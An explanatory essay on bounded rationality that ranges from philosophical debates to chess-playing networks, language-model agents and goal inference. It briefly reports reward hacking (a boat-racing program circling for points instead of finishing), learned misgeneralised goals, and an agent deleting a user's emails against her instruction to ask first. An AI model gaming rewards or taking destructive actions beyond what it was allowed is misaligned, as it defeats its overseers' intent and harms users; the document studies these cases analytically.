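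All these results are about short lists of ready-made procedures. A program that isn't a list might do better on the same machine, but nobody has a comparable method of finding the best program of a richer kind. Russell and Subramanian say that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve for these richer programs, which is one reason they relaxed the standard. An agent that learns during its life may also have to keep rewriting its program as it becomes out of date, if its memory is too small for one lasting solution.

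The designer must also know which environments are likely, because the best program is best only on average over the situations she had in mind. If she expects the deadline within 10 seconds but it usually comes within 4, the medium procedure alone will almost always be too late. She should have chosen the quick procedure, either on its own or at the start of a list.

### Is a cheap heuristic a failure of rationality?

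In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people had judged how well each description fitted Linda, which is much easier than working with probabilities.

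Defenders of ideal norms think such answers are irrational however little effort they take. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a standard can apply to people who cannot meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a mother who cannot bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime. Many people would still say the evidence justifies believing he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also compared rational norms to the standard for a top grade, which most students can't reach. This comparison is weaker, since it would be strange to set a grade that no student could ever earn.

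An ideal norm can also explain why some limited reasoners are better than others. A careful adult notices more of the contradictions in her beliefs than a small child does, and we can describe this as coming closer to perfect consistency. But coming closer isn't always worthwhile, because an adult who spent all day looking for contradictions would become more consistent but have no time for anything else.

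Other philosophers have proposed weaker norms. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak required only that an agent sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that this kind of condition demands too little. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would satisfy it. Cherniak responded by requiring more where human memory makes a conclusion easy to reach, but this leaves it unclear what to require of someone whose memory is unusually good or bad.

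John Pollock objected to ideal norms for planning. A person who makes 300 decisions in a week, with two options each time, has about 10⁹⁰ possible plans, which is too many to compare. Pollock thought that she should adopt a good enough plan and keep looking for small improvements, and that this is fully rational. He also doubted that anyone could define "optimal" so that an optimal plan would normally exist. If he was right, even an ideal agent might have no best plan to choose.

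### Thorstad's two paradoxes

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines someone booking a hotel for a conference. She decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is a sensible way to avoid a long search, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and to book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her booking.

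She seems to have acted irrationally by following a rational method. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality. The economist Frank Knight accepted this conclusion in 1921, writing that when thinking costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to avoid the contradiction. The other paradox he discusses is the regress of thinking about how to think.

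Simon's solution was to call an action rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the hotel booking rational. Thorstad objects with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Some evidence suggests that people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong are aware that they may be making a mistake. They may also have a sensible policy for deciding when to check a quick answer, since checking every one would take too long. On Simon's view, if the policy is rational, then so is the answer it produces. Thorstad thinks the policy may be rational even though the belief that the ball costs 10 cents is not.

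Another solution is to lower the standard, so that any good enough action counts as rational. Michael Slote defended such a view with the example of someone who sells her house for a satisfactory price, though she could get more without delay or risk. Thorstad replies that she has no good reason to refuse the extra money, which she could at least give to charity. The original argument for satisficing was that it saves effort, but accepting the lower price saves her none.

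Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. An action or a method of deciding is rational if no available alternative has higher expected utility, and the effort of deciding counts when judging a method. The woman's method was therefore rational, although her booking was not. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they apply to different things. The regress is also no longer a difficulty, because the agent faces several separate problems. Each has its own solution, and at a high enough level the solution is usually not to deliberate.

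The hotel guest had seen the better room, so her booking departs from what an ideal agent with her goal and observations would have done, but the rule that produced it could still be the best program for her. Some people will find it odd to call her booking irrational when she had no better way to choose. Thorstad replies that for limited agents we should give at least as much weight to the method as to the action. In his example, a mother is so busy with urgent problems that she takes out a loan she can't repay and loses her home. He thinks borrowing the money was irrational, but that anyone deciding how to treat her should consider that she had divided her attention as well as she could.

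### Which limits count?

A machine that can run only one program is bounded optimal whatever it does. The standard therefore depends heavily on what we count as the machine and what as the program. If we treated a person's bad habits as part of the machine, almost everything she did would count as the best she could do.

We usually excuse people for their limited memory and processing speed, but not for using unreliable heuristics or overestimating how well they drive. In 2022, the philosopher Jennifer Carr argued that wherever theorists of bounded rationality draw this line, they could equally well have drawn it somewhere else.

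Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that the limits that count are those of the agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is one such limit. Forgetting a partner's birthday doesn't count, because the same memory could have held the date. Using an unreliable heuristic doesn't count either if the person's architecture allowed a better one.

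Thorstad's distinction is close to Russell and Subramanian's distinction between architecture and program, but it is harder to apply to people. An engineer can read a computer's speed and memory from its specification, but a person's skills change with practice, and a 30-year habit may be nearly as hard to change as her memory capacity. Thorstad admits that he can't draw a perfectly clear line, but points out that we accept many distinctions with unclear cases, such as the one between innocent and blameworthy ignorance.

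Thorstad also distinguishes two ways of understanding the dispute. Ideal and bounded rationality may be separate standards, so that someone can meet one and fail the other. Or there may be only one kind of rationality, with ideal and bounded theorists disagreeing about what it requires. Thorstad leans towards the second view, on which calling someone irrational for not checking millions of beliefs is like calling her irrational for not lifting a five-ton boulder. If the standards are separate, much of the disagreement disappears, because Tversky and Kahneman can be right that people's answers about Linda violate probability theory even if the method behind those answers is good for most questions.

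### Gigerenzer's case against optimising under constraints

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects both the view that heuristics are failures and the view that they are optimal given limits on storage and processing. In *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality* (2024), he complains that economists "hijacked" Simon's idea of bounded rationality by turning it into optimisation under constraints, while psychologists turned it into a study of biases. He thinks Simon wanted to study how people actually decide, including when nobody can list the outcomes or calculate the best choice, and how their minds are adapted to their surroundings.

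One of his objections is that adding costs makes the optimum harder to find. Someone choosing a hotel would have to compare the rooms and also work out the expected benefit of looking at each further one. This is a good objection to any theory in which people do that calculation in their heads. It has less force against bounded optimality, in which the agent only has to run a program that experience or a designer may have selected.

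Gigerenzer also argues that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated one, even when computation is unlimited. Suppose a shop sells 95 loaves on Monday and 105 on Tuesday. Someone who fits a trend would expect 115 on Wednesday, while someone who takes the average would expect 100. If sales actually vary at random around a steady level, the more flexible trend method fits chance variation as if it were a pattern, and its expected squared error in estimating that level is ten times that of the average.

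An ideal agent would not make this mistake, because it would give the right weight to the possibility that there is no trend. Such cases show that a simple rule can beat a more complicated one, but not that it can beat ideal use of the same evidence. Gigerenzer can reply that in the situations he cares about, nobody knows the right weights. Russell and Subramanian face the same difficulty, because their designer needs a probability for each environment.

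Gigerenzer's alternative is to collect simple heuristics and find out where each one works. One is to bet on the tennis player whose name you recognise when you don't recognise the other. According to the encyclopedia, Gigerenzer found that this rule picked the winner in about 70% of Wimbledon matches. It works only for people who know a little about tennis, since experts recognise both names and people who know nothing about the game recognise neither. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer suggest more generally that the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment may be related, rather than separate obstacles to good decisions.

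To test whether a heuristic works well, we have to compare its results with those of other methods in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian compare programs in the same way, but they also claim that some program must be best. Gigerenzer doesn't need that claim because he is looking only for a rule that does well.

He still needs to explain how people know when to use each rule. If the famous player injures her leg in the first set, a sensible spectator stops relying on her name. But someone who checks for injuries, bad weather and every other exception before each bet may do nearly as much work as the heuristic was supposed to save.

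## What trained AI systems compute and what they store

Russell and Subramanian's designer has to find a good program among far more candidates than anyone could check. For most current AI systems, training does this search automatically. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations controlled by millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the network's architecture, and training then changes the numbers a little at a time to improve the network's score. The final numbers act as the program, which has to fit inside the network and produce each output in a fixed number of steps.

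A trained AI system may store ready-made responses, search for a good action while it runs, or do both. Stored responses are quick to use but may not suit an unfamiliar situation, which a search can handle if it has enough time.

### Responses worked out in advance

Computer scientists call it direct optimisation when a system works out the best action for the situation it is in. In amortised optimisation, the system does most of the computation beforehand, by learning a function that goes straight from situations to good actions:

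$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(a \mid s) \qquad\qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,L\big(a^*(s),\, f_\phi(s)\big)\,\big]$$

The formula on the left is direct optimisation, where *a*\* is the best action in situation *s*. In the formula on the right, *f* is a network with adjustable numbers φ, and *L* measures how far the network's response is from a good one, averaged over many training situations. According to the *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, amortised methods can solve problems many orders of magnitude faster than methods that solve each one from scratch.

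Training a network resembles caching. For example, a company could have a language model write 100 answers to each question and send the one that a scoring program rates highest. The company could instead train the model until its first answer usually scores well, which moves most of the computation from answering to training. Unlike a cache, the trained network also responds to situations that did not occur in its training.

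A direct optimiser gets closer to the best action in any situation when it has more time, whereas more training brings an amortised system closer to the solutions in its training data, including any mistakes in them.

### When training might produce a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search.

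In their simple model, an environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training can apply *P* bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the remaining options. Giving the network the ability to search uses up *f*(*x*) of these bits, but the network can then apply *x* bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Training divides the remaining bits among the *N* situations, so the best amount of search is

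$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and 200 of them are needed to build a search that contributes 10 bits in each kind of situation. With ten kinds of situation, a network that only stores responses has 100 bits for each, while one that also searches has 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds, the network that only stores responses has 10 bits for each, while the one that also searches has 8 + 10 = 18. Search therefore becomes more useful as the environment becomes more varied.

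Limiting a program's length also favours search. Suppose the way out of a maze passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,250 bytes, while a program that searches for the way out might need only 500. But the list gives each turn immediately, and the search may have to explore most of the maze first. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalising a program's length favours learned search, while penalising its running time favours heuristics worked out during training.

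They presented this as speculation. Their model also assumes that what a network learns in one situation never helps in another. In practice it often does help, which is largely why neural networks are useful.

In 2019, the best programs for chess and Go combined a neural network with a hand-written search algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues thought a simple network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well on its own. Later experiments on board games are relevant to this prediction.

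### Trading training for search in Hex

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned board games by playing against itself. Its network proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to propose the moves the search selected, so the results of past searches become stored responses.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. More training kept reducing the search needed until the program examined only one position before each move.

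Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. Suppose the original training takes as much computation as a million moves. Ten times the training then takes as much extra computation as nine million moves, and saves fourteen fifteenths of the computation on each later move. The savings equal the extra training computation after about 9.6 million moves.

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. He suggested that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

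*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found similar relationships between computation and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that a smaller network can be better when time per move is limited, because each evaluation takes less computation.

### Grandmaster chess without a separate search

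Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess using only what it had learned in training. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. The roughly 15 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these evaluations. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted evaluation.

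The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The researchers also held a tournament between programs, in which a 200-point rating lead corresponds to scoring about three out of every four points.

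| Program | Separate search during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

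Adding search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. DeepMind's network was also about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had trained it. The network's design may explain part of that gap, since Ruoss and colleagues report that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) played better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation.

DeepMind's network sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning, which an observer might have taken for indifference to winning. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded the chance of winning as 100%, however many moves the checkmate would take, so the network wasn't trained to favour checkmate in three moves over checkmate in five. It also had no memory of its previous move, so it could begin one winning plan, switch to another, and end up with a draw.

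The main fault was in the training target. Even a perfect prediction of the recorded values would have rated both plans equally, so more computation would not have solved the problem, although a memory of the current plan would also have helped. Missing information caused a different error. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network received only the current board, so it couldn't detect when a repetition was coming.

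### Looking ahead inside the network

A network may look ahead within its own calculations even without a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that chooses moves for the chess engine Leela. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker version could not.

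In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers for one square at a time to see how much each affected White's first move. Across all the puzzles, changing the numbers for the square of White's second move in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had an effect equivalent to lowering it only to about 37%. A simple program could read White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

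These results show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose puzzles likely to require it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, which seemed to be near the limit. The network also considered alternative lines of play, and its methods varied with the type of position. This partly supports the 2019 prediction, but following a few lines of play is much less than a full tree search.

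Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can compute the correct move but play a different one. They calculated which move the network would have played at each layer if later layers had contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the move from an earlier layer was correct, but the final layer replaced it, usually with a safer one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to a forced checkmate.

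The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

Leela's network probably made this error because it was never trained on such positions and applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. Flawed training targets don't explain the error. When Sandmann and colleagues took the search that generates these targets and ran it on the same puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The full engine also found the correct moves with enough search. The network's preference therefore resembles a rule of thumb that usually saves computation, although the experiment doesn't show that a larger network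 would have learned the exceptions.

In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that estimates who is winning gave a higher chance of victory after the correct move than after the move the network played. This counts against the conclusion, which an observer might draw, that the network valued safety above winning.

### Do language-model agents know when a task is simple?

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Such an agent has to decide how much to read before it acts. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measure wasted effort by comparing an agent's actual cost with the lowest cost of completing the task:

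$$\mathrm{ACRR} = \frac{C_{\mathrm{actual}} - C_{\mathrm{min}}}{C_{\mathrm{min}}}$$

The Agent Cognitive Redundancy Ratio measures how much an agent wastes, using a combined measure of time, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), tool calls and files read in full. A score of 0 means no waste, and a score of 4 means the agent used five times the resources necessary.

Yin and Feng's main experiment simulated 121 editing tasks, using hand-written policies in place of a language model. A policy that read every file before editing completed all the tasks, with an average score of 12.9. Their own policy guessed how much of the project a task involved, tried the smallest edit that might work, and looked further only if a check failed. It also completed every task, with a score of 0.55. When it couldn't look further, it completed only 85%.

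The policy that read everything was a deliberate worst case, so Yin and Feng also tested a real model, GPT-4o (2024). They gave it five tasks in a ten-file software library, and it attempted each task three times under each of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Files read | Tokens | Time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 2.0 | 98,611 | 192 seconds | 12 of 15 |
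| Alternate between reasoning and acting | 2.0 | 83,878 | 166 seconds | 15 of 15 |
| Estimate the task first | 1.7 | 80,503 | 158 seconds | 14 of 15 |

Even when told to read everything, GPT-4o opened only one to four files, so it did not show the extreme waste seen in the simulation. When it estimated the task first, it used 18% fewer tokens than when told to read everything, but only 4% fewer than with the ordinary instructions. Estimating first made little difference on the simplest edits. With so few runs of one older model, the 4% difference could easily be due to chance.

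The experiment does show that instructions can change how much effort the same model uses, so unnecessary reading does not always mean that an agent is unable to judge the task. Its instructions and training may simply not make it consider how much processing that reading takes. Foster (2026) similarly argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents need spending budgets they can take into account while choosing what to do. Ordinary computer systems stop a program after it exceeds a limit, by which time an agent may already have spent the money.

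The agent in Di Gioia's *Cognitive Friction* (2026) scores each possible request for information by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty, then subtracting penalties for delay and network congestion. It acts when no request would reduce uncertainty enough to outweigh the penalties. In a simulated medical emergency, patients did 36 points better on a measure of their condition than with agents that ignored these penalties. Better stopping rules alone gained at most 4 of these points, so most of the gain came from choosing quicker tests. However, the agent counts any reduction in uncertainty as a benefit, so it could still request a test that distinguishes two illnesses with the same treatment.

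### Making language models reason for longer or shorter

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them use more computation on some questions than on others. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The change raised its score on a US mathematics competition from 15 to 17 out of 30.

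Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple questions with irrelevant details. In one, someone has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% chance that the apple is a particular variety, and the model has to say how many pieces of fruit she has. The longer the Claude models in the study reasoned, the more such details distracted them. The cost of computation can't explain these errors, because the models did better when they computed less.

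Developers can also penalise long reasoning during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every thousand tokens of reasoning subtract 0.05. Another 2,000 tokens would then subtract 0.10. If they raised the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%, the expected gain would be only 0.05, so training would favour stopping. Training would favour continuing if they raised the chance from 30% to 60%, an expected gain of 0.30.

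In 2025, Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette trained models with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. The models wrote much less with little loss of accuracy, and shortened their reasoning more on easy problems than on hard ones. This is good evidence that the penalty affected how much the models reasoned, because the amount changed when the researchers changed the penalty. But the models may have learned which kinds of question need little work, without estimating the value of each further step.

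### When an agent's history no longer fits

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's instructions, actions and results all have to fit inside it. A long history uses a lot of computation even before the window is full, because the model normally receives all of it again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 2.6 million in total. Providers reduce this work by caching some of the calculations.

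Many agents therefore replace older parts of their history with a summary, which may leave out something important. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw began deleting her emails although she had told it to ask first. By her account, her inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise its history, and the summary left out her instruction. Someone who saw only the deletions might have thought the agent was ignoring her wishes. Her account is not experimental evidence, but it fits what we would expect from an agent with limited storage.

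Agents can often discard much of their history without harm. In 2025 Tobias Lindenbauer and colleagues compared ways of shortening the history of agents that fix software. Leaving out old tool results roughly halved the cost and worked about as well as writing summaries. One model solved 54.8% of its tasks this way and 53.8% when it kept everything, so much of the history was clutter in Harman's sense.

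Models can also lose track of instructions that still fit in the window. In another 2025 study, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either in one message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out, although the conversations were short enough to fit. The models often guessed at an answer before they had all the details and then relied too heavily on that guess, a mistake that a larger window would not correct.

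A researcher can test whether an agent has lost an instruction by repeating it just before the agent acts. If the agent then follows the instruction, the earlier failure was probably due to memory or attention. If the agent still disregards it, lost text can't be the explanation.

### When the reward is at fault

Some behaviour that looks like a failure to pursue a goal comes from rewarding the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. With more computation it might have circled more efficiently, but circling would still have scored more than finishing.

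An agent trained with a good reward can also learn the wrong goal if the training situations are too similar. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and would score the same in training either way. If it learned to look for red things and was later put in a maze with blue doors and a red object, extra time to plan would only help it reach the red object faster.

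Flawed rewards may also explain some of the long reasoning in language models. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a widely used training method favours long wrong answers over short ones. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a 10,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token answer. When the researchers removed this division, wrong answers became shorter and accuracy did not fall. Wang found that models reasoned for longer on visual puzzles when they failed, but his result does not show whether the models had learned from such a reward. They could have kept working because the puzzles were difficult and they had not found an answer, because their training was flawed, or for both reasons.

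## Inferring the goal of an agent with limited computation

People catch wasps with jars of sugar water that are easy to enter and hard to leave. Morgan Rogers uses this example in *Goal-directedness*, a post about how to judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal. An observer who assumed that wasps pursue their goals perfectly would have to conclude that they want to be in the jar, because we would expect a wasp that wanted sugar to carry it home, and a trapped wasp never does. We have good reason to think this conclusion is false.

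Rogers finds the same problem in chess. Suppose a weak player loses nine games out of ten. If we assume she plays perfectly for whatever result she wants, nine of the games are evidence that she wants to lose and only one is evidence that she wants to win.

A weak chess player's individual moves are better evidence of her goal than her results are. If she wanted to lose, she could give away her queen in the first few moves. If she wants to win, she will usually take an unprotected queen and give checkmate when it takes only one move. Finding these moves takes little computation, so limited computation would be a poor explanation for missing them. Easy decisions therefore tend to reveal more about an agent's goal than hard ones, although the observer has to know which decisions are easy for that agent.

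### Four layers of explanation

Rogers proposes explaining an agent's behaviour by both its goal and its limitations. The explanation has four layers. For three of them, the observer starts from what an ideal agent would have and describes how the real agent differs.

| Layer | Ideal agent | Wasp |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | knows that it cannot leave the jar | overestimates its chance of getting out |
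| Goal | bring nutritious food to the nest | the same |
| Knowledge | uses everything it could have observed | has found only some of the food nearby |
| Reasoning | works out the best trip | misjudges how much it can carry |

The wasp's mistake about the jar is enough to explain why it flies in. Each further difference from an ideal agent makes the explanation longer, so the observer should add one only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the extra length.

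In another of Rogers's examples, an animal cannot tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. Suppose a poisonous berry is worth −100 to the animal, a sweet one is worth 2, and one berry in 20 is poisonous. The average berry is then worth −3.1, so the animal should avoid all the berries. An observer who can tell the berries apart might wrongly think that the animal dislikes the sweet ones.

Stored answers can mislead an observer too. Rogers imagines a chess program, Shallow Green, that has memorised how to win certain endgames but treats its two knights as different pieces. If it reaches one of these endgames with the wrong knight, it doesn't recognise it and may lose. An observer could explain this as a failed lookup, or suppose that Shallow Green is playing a slightly different game very well, one in which it matters which knight is left.

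### When the heuristic makes the goal redundant

To predict a limited agent accurately, an observer has to describe the heuristic it uses, but that description then replaces the goal, which was supposed to be the main part of the explanation. Rogers does not resolve this difficulty. Suppose a chess program always captures the most valuable piece it can, and otherwise advances the leftmost pawn that can move. Anyone who knows this rule can predict nearly every move, and the predictions are equally accurate whether the observer adds that the program "wants to win" or that it "wants to lose".

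The goal may still help predict how the heuristic will change. A person who wants to win will probably stop using the capturing rule after it has lost her a few games. For a program that never changes, the goal can at most explain why its designer chose the rule.

Rogers also conjectures that an observer can account for any behaviour by making just one layer complicated enough. The wasp may want to be in the jar, mistake the jar for its nest, fail to notice the glass, or be unable to think beyond the next drop of sugar. If this is right, an observer can always blame an agent's limits for behaviour that comes from its goal, or the reverse.

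### A maximiser and a contrarian that act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The observer knows the policy and looks for a pair that would produce it:

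$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose our driver takes the motorway when the radio reports that it is clear, and the back road when it reports a jam. At least three pairs of goal and computational limits fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Score for the road she takes | Score for the other road | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score |
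| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | follows her rule whatever the scores |

All three make the same choice every day, so watching her for longer won't show which one she is. The difference matters to a friend who wants to choose a road for her. The friend should copy her if she is a maximiser and do the opposite if she is a contrarian.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the driver's behaviour doesn't show whether she wants something or its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair of scores and way of choosing. Suppose the explanation we find reasonable takes a million bits. Since it predicts the driver's behaviour, a short addition turns it into her policy, and a second turns that policy into any of the pairs in the table. If the two additions take 200 bits in total, each of these pairs takes at most 1,000,200 bits. We can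 also reverse both the scores and the way she chooses in the reasonable explanation by adding little more than two minus signs, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple.

This proof assumes a programming language in which the additions are short. Someone could design a language that made the reasonable explanation the shortest, but they would need to know beforehand which explanation to favour. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is probably longer than the ones in the table, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

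Counting running time as well as length does not rule out all the strange explanations. A maximiser that scores each road by checking whether it matches the policy is slow, because it has to run the policy once for every road. But an indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it is as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two planners, including this maximiser, can be rewritten to be nearly as fast if planners may inspect the program that calculates their scores.

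The result also affects experiments that give an agent more time. If a driver takes shorter routes when she has longer to plan, she could want a short trip and plan better with more time, or she could want a long trip and plan in a way that works against her goal, more so the longer she plans. To conclude that she wants a short trip, we have to assume that thinking longer usually brings people closer to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from observations alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

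Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions can also help us infer its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards. Bob is betting very confidently, but she stays in. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances by his confidence. If Alice were a program, we could see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know what each variable in the program stood for, and we don't have that information for a human brain.

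*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) claims more generally that anyone who knows both an agent's behaviour and its planner can deduce its preferences. This can't hold for a planner that ignores its reward function, but it shows why a realistic model of the planner is so useful.

### Inferring a goal and a computing budget together

Even children of 18 months can work out what an adult was trying to do from a failed attempt. Computer scientists call the corresponding problem for machines inverse reinforcement learning. A common method assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, but sometimes makes random mistakes:

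$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta R(s,a)}$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The chance of a mistake depends on how much better one action is than another, but not on how hard the better action is to find.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an agent in a maze. When the agent can easily find both a blue star and an orange one, it goes to the orange star. When the orange star is no further away but is harder to find, it goes to the blue one. A fixed preference between the stars can't alone explain both choices, but an agent that prefers orange and can look only a few steps ahead would make both.

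Jacob and colleagues infer the goal and the number of steps (the budget) together. For each possible goal and budget, they calculate how likely the agent would be to behave as it did, then find the goal and the mix of budgets that fit best. Starting again for every budget would take a lot of computation, so they assume that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, which produces the answers for smaller budgets as it runs. For example, a search that looks 20 steps ahead has already produced the answers for 1 to 19 steps.

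Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps to look ahead. The method predicted an agent's next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the random-mistakes model, and inferred the budgets almost perfectly. They attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of each exit's value to the agent, but the agents also chose partly at random, so no model could have predicted every move. The test was favourable because the agents behaved exactly as the method assumed.

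The results for people were less striking. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The budget is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will interpret a word. Over 46,994 rounds, the new method and the random-mistakes model each identified the colour around 83 to 84% of the time. In chess, the new method predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival model that varied how far players trusted their first impressions over their search.

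The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. This is good evidence that the method measures something like the amount of thinking. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess test doesn't show whether the method can infer a goal.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues focused on plans that fail. Their simulated agent searches for a plan using a limited amount of computation, carries out the part it has found, and then plans again. In one maze, its goal is a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its only key to get closer to the gem, but its plan misses the need to collect two other keys first, so it gets stuck. Their method still identifies the blue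 gem as the goal. It keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit the agent's actions.

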